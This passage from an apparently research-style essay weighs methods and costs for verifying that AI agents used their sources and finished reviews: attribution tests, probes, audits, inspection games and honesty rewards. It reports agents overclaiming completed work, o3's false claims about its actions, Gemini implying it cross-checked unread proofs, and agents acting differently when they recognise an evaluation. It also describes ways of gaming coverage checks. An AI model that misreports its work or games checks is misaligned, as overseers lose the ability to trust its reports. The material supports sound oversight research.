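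| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Cited pages supported between 39% and 77% of claims for the 11 proprietary models, and between 24% and 51% for the three open-weight ones. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The method may also understate support, because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. The sample may be smaller than the 130 research questions the paper describes, since its success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible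 with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much higher rates of supported citations on another benchmark, from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The share of unsupported citations seems to depend heavily on the system and on how strict the judge is.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search. With a limit of two tool calls, the linked pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. They attribute this to models mixing up facts when they gather too many. If they are right, more text in context can make an agent less reliable in reporting what each source says.

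A model can use a page and still misstate what it says, so checking whether the page supports a claim doesn't settle whether the model used it. A right answer can also rest on bad steps. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 2,790 runs by research agents and found that 36.9% of the successful runs contained a step that relied on a mistaken, unsupported or premature claim. Their auditing tool lists the claims an agent relied on and checks whether the log directly supports, weakly supports, doesn't support or contradicts each one.

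### Changing the source and asking again

To find out whether an answer depended on a source, a verifier can change the source and repeat the question. For the claim that file 88 sets a timeout of 30 seconds, the test has five steps:

1. Save the context as it stood just before the agent made the claim.
2. Make one copy without file 88.
3. Make another copy in which the timeout is 37 seconds, changing the value wherever else it appears.
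4. Ask for the timeout many times with each version, because a model's answers vary from run to run.
5. Compare how often each answer appears.

*The Deterministic Horizon* defines the effect of removing a source as

effect = Pr(claim, with the source) − Pr(claim, without the source)

Suppose 100 runs of each version give these answers:

| Version of file 88 | "30 seconds" | "37 seconds" | Other |
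|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Removed | 70 | 1 | 29 |
| Altered to 37 seconds | 9 | 88 | 3 |

Removing the file lowers the share of runs that answer "30 seconds" from 95% to 70%, an effect of 25 percentage points. This is the recall rate minus the closed-book rate, the same gap that determines how well spot queries work. With n runs of each version, the standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

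where p₁ and p₀ are the shares with and without the file. Here it is about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 15 to 35 points. With only 20 runs of each version and the same shares, it would run from about 3 to 47.

Altering the file has a much larger effect than removing it. The share of runs that answer "37 seconds" rises from 0% to 88%, so the model usually follows the file even though it could often have guessed the original value. Alteration is the better test for a review, where the user wants the agent to notice anything unexpected, because it measures whether the model follows the source's contents. Removal only measures whether the model needed the source. But an odd value may attract more attention than an ordinary one, so a model that reports 37 seconds might still have relied on memory when the file contained 30.

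Repeating an entire review is harder than repeating one question, because a small change can lead an agent to take different steps. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly deleting 10% of an agent's reasoning reduced the total input it processed by 60.5%, while deleting 20% reduced it by only 44.0%. If a report changes after someone removes file 88, the cause may be a different series of searches rather than the missing text.

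*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the earlier steps fixed and changing only what the model sees at one decision, as the five steps above do. But the agent may already have written notes about file 88, and removing the file while leaving the notes would make the file look unimportant.

### Scoring every part of the context

Context attribution methods score each part of the context by its effect on an answer. Many keep the original answer and measure how likely the model is to produce it when parts of the context are removed. This avoids generating hundreds of new answers, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which a customer with only a chat window doesn't have.

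Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite, one of the best-known methods, in 2024. It removes random combinations of passages and fits a linear formula that predicts the answer's probability from which passages remain. Each passage's score is its weight in the formula.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies attribution to agents' conversations, tracing an answer back through the earlier messages it depended on. This could help when an agent writes a report from its notes, since it can connect the report to a note and the note to a file. Each use of ContextCite took 64 passes over the conversation, while a method based on the model's attention took one. The extra passes improved accuracy only slightly. On one benchmark with the small model Phi-4-mini, ContextCite scored 55.3 out of 100 for finding the links between messages, compared with 52.3 for the attention method.

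The most direct method removes one part at a time. For 100 files this takes 100 evaluations, but for 100,000 tokens it takes 100,000. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate all the effects with a number of evaluations that depends on the desired accuracy and not on the length of the context. For an error of about ε, the number is proportional to

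√(log(1/ε)) / ε

With ε = 0.01, this comes to about 215, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Each evaluation also takes more work than an ordinary run.

The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, which roughly means that complicated interactions between missing parts have little effect. Llama-3.2-1B behaved consistently with this assumption, but it has only about one billion parameters. The method also works backwards through the model's calculations, so running it requires the weights.

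### Sources that confirm what the model already knew

Removal tests give a low score to any source that matches what the model would have answered without it. If the closed-book rate for the timeout were 95%, removing file 88 would have little effect, even if the model had taken the value from the file every time. The tests can also miss the influence of two files that state the same rule, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

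*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives an example from the documentation of pandas, a data-analysis library. A passage correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1. A model that learned this in training would give the same answer without the passage, so the passage may get an attribution score near zero even though it supports the answer.

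One study compared attribution scores before and after training a model on material that overlapped with its context. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings of the passages was between 0.36 and 0.43 for ContextCite and three other methods, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Trinh and colleagues count these changes as failures, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. But if the aim is to find what the model relied on, some of the changes may be correct, since a model that has learned a fact may no longer need the passage. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify passages that repeated something from training, and found that the methods couldn't do this reliably.

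There is some evidence that models use sources that confirm what they already know. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal values, to judge whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either would have been enough, the probes pointed to the context in 87.1% of cases. When the context was irrelevant, they pointed to memory in 92% of cases. If the probes are right, an answer that stays the same when a source is removed doesn't show that the agent ignored the source.

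### Looking for ungrounded answers inside the model

*Mirage Probes* uses similar classifiers to find answers that a vision model gave without relying on the image. The researchers asked two open-weight models questions with and without the image. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and grounded if, without the image, the model replied that it couldn't see one. To stop the classifiers from relying on the subject of the question, the researchers trained some of them on matched pairs, in which two slightly different wordings of a question about the same image produced one mirage and one grounded answer.

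The accuracy of these probes varied with the model, the benchmark and the part of the model they examined. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The words of the answer only | 45–67% |
| Internal values with the image present | 57–81% |
| The difference in internal values with and without the image | 71–97% |

The probes that used internal values with the image present outperformed the text classifier on every benchmark, though sometimes by only a point or two. At 75% accuracy, with errors split evenly, a probe would wrongly flag about 25 of every 100 grounded answers. That might be accurate enough to choose which answers to inspect, but not to accuse an agent of ignoring a source.

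The figures for the last type of probe probably overstate how well it works. The researchers assigned the labels partly by checking whether the answers were similar with and without the image. The probe then compared the model's internal values in the same two conditions, so it may have detected little more than that similarity.

The labels also have the same weakness as a removal test. If a model could have guessed the answer but did look at the image, its answer would still count as a mirage. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are approximate and that they haven't shown that the signal they found causes ungrounded answers.

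Someone would have to train and test similar probes on text before using them to check a review of 100 files. The verifier would also need the model's internal values, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have. The customer can still upload an altered copy of a file and see whether the report changes.

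## How much checking is worth its cost?

Uploading an altered file and asking for a new report means paying for the review again. Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on its price, its chance of finding a problem, and the harm that problem would do. The proof review in OverclaimBench is a good test case because Smyth and colleagues measured its size at 240 proofs in a workspace of 380,878 tokens.

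### One review at current prices

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, but charge less for cached input, which is text the model processed recently and doesn't have to process again in full. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. At these prices, sending the model all the files once costs $3.05.

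An agent's reading costs more because the harness resends the whole context at each step. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 25% surcharge for storing text in the cache for five minutes. If that surcharge applies here, reading everything costs $4.69 when the agent opens ten proofs at a time. When it opens them one at a time, it reprocesses 45.5 million cached tokens and the cost rises to $12.91.

The table compares the cost of checking this review at the same prices. I assumed 100 tokens for each question, 100 for each answer, and 20,000 tokens of output for a second review. The staff times are rough guesses and exclude initial setup.

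| Check | Tokens processed | Token cost | Added time | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript matching, with a model judging the report's wording | 5,500 | $0.06 | Under a minute | None |
| Receipts | None | $0 | Under 15 milliseconds per response | None |
| 20 questions in one batch | 0.4 million | $0.17 | About a minute | 1 hour |
| 20 questions in separate copies | 7.6 million | $1.62 | About a minute | 1 hour |
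| Counterfactual test of one claim, 20 runs of each version | 15 million | $5.11 | Minutes | 30 minutes |
| Full second reading, ten files at a time | 4.8 million | $5.49 | As long as the first | 30 minutes |
| Computation proof for a 32-billion-parameter model | 0.4 million | About $17 | About 7 hours | Unknown |

The time for receipts comes from Basu, whose system takes another 200 to 500 milliseconds when it cross-checks an outside agent's work. The counterfactual test takes more compute per run than the questions because, when a file halfway through the context is changed, the model must reprocess everything after it.

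The figures for the proof are extrapolated from Solberg's timings at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, and cover a single call to a model much smaller than the leading ones. FlashProve's proofs take 72 to 94 times as much computation as the run itself. If the same ratio held for Claude Fable 5.2 and prices rose in proportion, a proof would cost $220 to $290.

Staff time can easily cost more than the tokens. At $100 an hour, a person who spends three minutes writing each of 20 questions adds $100 to a check that uses $1.62 of tokens. A model could write the questions for about 40 cents, since it needs only the file each question is about.

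### Separate copies or one batch

Putting each question to a separate copy of the session keeps the answers independent, but each copy has to process the entire context, so 20 copies process 7.6 million tokens. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, that is twice the cost of sending the files once. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a larger discount for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's discount for Claude Fable 5.2 is larger still:

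| Model | Sending the files once | 20 cached copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3.05 | $1.52 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $3.05 | $3.05 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.76 | $1.52 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.29 | $0.57 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7.62 | $15.24 | 2 |

Google also charges for storing the cache, which adds about 19 cents an hour for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are high partly because OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens (*GPT-6 Astra*). If the same rule applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, both of its figures double.

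These prices apply only while the text is still in the cache. A verifier who waits until the next day has to pay to process the session again, which raises the cost of 20 separate questions on Claude Fable 5.2 from $1.62 to $5.35. Asking ten questions about every file, as in the exhaustive test described earlier, would cost about $194 even with the text still cached, enough to repeat the entire review 35 times.

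Measuring the closed-book rate can also cost more than the test. If the verifier withholds one file at a time and leaves the others in place, the model must reprocess about half of the context for each question. A trial of 20 questions then costs about $31.

One batch of 20 questions costs 17 cents, but the answers are no longer independent. A question about the refund limit might name the file that another question asks the agent to identify. If any two answers have a correlation of r, n questions estimate coverage about as precisely as

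n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a batch of 20 is worth about 7 independent questions. Five batches of four would be worth about 15 and cost 48 cents, provided that only questions in the same batch influence one another.

### When a check pays for itself

Let q be the chance that the agent left a gap and didn't disclose it, and L the expected loss if nobody notices. Without a check, the expected loss is qL.

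A check costs C and detects a gap with probability d. Once it does, someone pays R to finish the review. The check also wrongly flags a share f of complete reviews, and each false alarm costs A to investigate. The expected cost with the check is therefore

C + (1 − q)fA + qdR + q(1 − d)L

This is less than qL when

C + (1 − q)fA < qdH

where H = L − R is the harm avoided by catching a gap. The check pays if its price plus the expected cost of false alarms is less than the chance of a gap, times the detection rate, times the harm avoided.

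OverclaimBench gives a starting point for q. Across all models, 54.6% of runs ended with an undisclosed gap. This figure excludes gaps the agent admitted, since the user learns about those without checking.

As a low-stakes case, suppose an agent summarises 240 old meeting notes for an internal newsletter. Assume that q is 50%, catching a gap avoids $5 of harm, and a false alarm wastes $10 of someone's time. Assume also that transcript matching detects 95% of gaps and wrongly flags 1% of complete reviews, while asking 20 questions detects 70% and wrongly flags 1.6%. Token costs are the same as for the proof review, with a model writing the questions.

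| Check | Cost, including false alarms | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript matching | $0.11 | $2.38 |
| 20 questions in one batch | $0.66 | $1.75 |
| 20 questions in separate copies | $2.11 | $1.75 |

Separate copies aren't worth their cost here. The batch would probably detect fewer of the gaps than assumed in the table, but it would be worth its cost even if it detected only 27% of them.

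For a high-stakes case, suppose the 240 files belong to a payments service and have a 20% chance of containing one serious defect, which would cost $200,000 if it reached customers. In OverclaimBench, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 25.8 percentage points more of the defects than agents that touched every file. If completing the review closes that gap, H is 0.2 × 0.258 × $200,000, or about $10,000.

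Now assume that q is only 10% and a false alarm costs $100. Transcript matching costs about $1 and avoids $950 of expected harm. Twenty separate questions written by a person cost $103 and avoid $700, so either check alone saves more than it costs.

The questions are no longer worth their cost once the transcript check has passed, because the chance of an undetected gap is then about 0.6% and the questions would prevent only about $39 of expected harm. This assumes the log is genuine. A verifier who suspects forgery can't rely on the log to put the chance that low, and might still find the questions worthwhile.

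A second reading can also find defects that the first agent missed despite opening every file. In OverclaimBench, agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of defects. Finding a quarter of those would be worth $3,240 on the same assumptions, and the second reading costs about $55 in tokens and staff time. The fraction could be smaller if both agents use the same model and make the same mistakes, but it would have to fall below 1% before the second reading cost more than it was worth.

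Improving the original review might also be a better use of the money than checking it. In the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported 49.9% of planted defects when they worked alone and 69.6% when they had to use subagents.

### Random audits

A company with thousands of reviews could run its expensive checks only on a random sample and rely on the threat of an audit to discourage the agent from skipping sources. Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) discuss how inspectors can use limited resources strategically against someone who wants to conceal violations.

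*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither the inspector nor the people being inspected can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, nobody breaks the rules and the inspections are a waste of money. If the inspector never inspects, people benefit from breaking the rules, so inspecting becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random.

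Suppose a contractor runs the agents and saves s on each job by letting them skip files. If the company catches it, the contractor loses the saving and pays a penalty P. With an audit rate of a and a detection rate of d, skipping gains the contractor on average

(1 − ad)s − adP

Skipping stops being profitable when

a ≥ s / (d(s + P))

If skipping saves $4, the penalty is $36, and audits detect 70% of skipped work, the company needs to audit about 14% of jobs. With a penalty of $396, it needs to audit only 1.4%.

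Skipping a single proof is much harder to detect, since it raises the chance of failing a 20-question test by only about 0.3 percentage points, but it also saves the contractor less than two cents. With the $36 penalty, auditing about 15% of jobs would still make skipping one proof unprofitable, although few contractors would calculate that precisely.

In equilibrium, the contractor still skips just often enough for an audit to break even. Ignoring false alarms, that rate is C/(dH), the same break-even chance as before, or about 1.5% in the payments example. A cheaper audit reduces the skipping rate, while a higher penalty only lets the company audit less often.

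The company can do better by announcing its audit rate and committing to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Michael Maschler's result that if an inspector commits to essentially the same rate as before, the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. The contractor can no longer hope to end the audits by behaving well. The contractor has to believe the announcement, so the company needs a random device with verifiable odds, such as a roulette wheel. At exactly the threshold rate, the contractor does equally well whether or not it complies, so a cautious company would audit slightly more often.

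This reasoning applies better to contractors and model providers than to the models themselves. A contractor pays the penalty and remembers it, but a failed audit in one session doesn't affect a model in the next unless someone trains it on the result or tells it about the audits. Carey observed that agents scan more carefully when they recognise an evaluation. This suggests that a warning in the instructions could help, though it doesn't show how much.

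Auditing during training can work even if the model has no information about the audit rate. If runs with skipped files score lower on average, training will favour other behaviour. When a check costs a few cents, developers can afford to apply it to every training run, and they can reserve sampling for more expensive checks.

### Checks as training rewards

After finding that o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to make its models more honest about their work by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure, according to Smyth and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5. In OverclaimBench runs where the review was incomplete, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have completed it 48.4% of the time and were misleading in some way 93.6% of the time.

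These results don't show that the training had no effect, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without that training for comparison. The three GPT-5.6 models made explicit false claims slightly less often than the average for all 12 models (48.4% vs. 52.8%), but they more often left the gap unmentioned (45.2% of incomplete runs vs. 27.5%). This may be because the training discouraged false statements more than silence.

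Admitting failure is the best an agent can do when a task is impossible, such as when a file is missing. But if all 240 proofs are available and the task is only tedious, the agent could finish it, and a developer wouldn't want to teach it to give up and confess.

If agents overclaim because graders reward convincing reports, giving the grader the transcript should help. But Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may be so easy that agents always do what they report, so training never distinguishes finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. In that case, a better grader would help only if training also included long, tedious tasks on which some agents skip part of the work.

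A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without reading properly. If developers rewarded agents for touching every file under OverclaimBench's one-line rule, an agent could score 100% by printing the first line of each proof. At 20 tokens a line, it would see about 1% of the text. If developers rewarded line coverage instead, the agent could load every file and barely attend to any of them.

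Penalising explicit false claims could encourage vague wording. In one OverclaimBench run, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 21 of the 240 proofs but reported that it had "cross-checked" all 240 against seminar minutes. The judge classified this as an omission because the agent never directly claimed to have read the proofs.

Developers can look for this kind of learning with a held-out check, one they never use as a reward. They might train on line coverage and test on planted defects. If coverage rises but the agent finds no more defects, it has probably learned to load files without examining them. The held-out check will gradually become less useful if developers keep choosing the models that score best on it, because that also selects for passing the check. They should also measure honesty on incomplete reviews alone. Otherwise, a model that finishes more reviews will look more honest even if it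 is just as likely to hide gaps in the ones it doesn't finish.

Developers can also reward agents for disclosing gaps, but the reward has to be the right size. Suppose a complete review earns 1 point and requires effort worth e points. A disclosed gap earns b. A hidden gap earns 1 if the check misses it and loses P if the check detects it, which happens with probability d. Disclosing a gap beats hiding it, and finishing beats disclosing, when

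1 − d(1 + P) < b < 1 − e

If the effort e is 0.3, the penalty P is 1 and the detection rate d is 0.25, the reward for admitting a gap should be between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, the agent does better by hiding the gap, and above 0.7 it does better by skipping the work and admitting it. If the check detects only 10% of gaps, no reward prevents both unless the penalty is above 2.

Only the first condition matters for an impossible task, because the agent can't finish it. A reward that works there may be too large for a long review. Developers could make the reward for disclosure increase with coverage, so that an agent that reads 200 proofs and lists the 40 it skipped gets a larger reward than one that reads 20 and lists the other 220.
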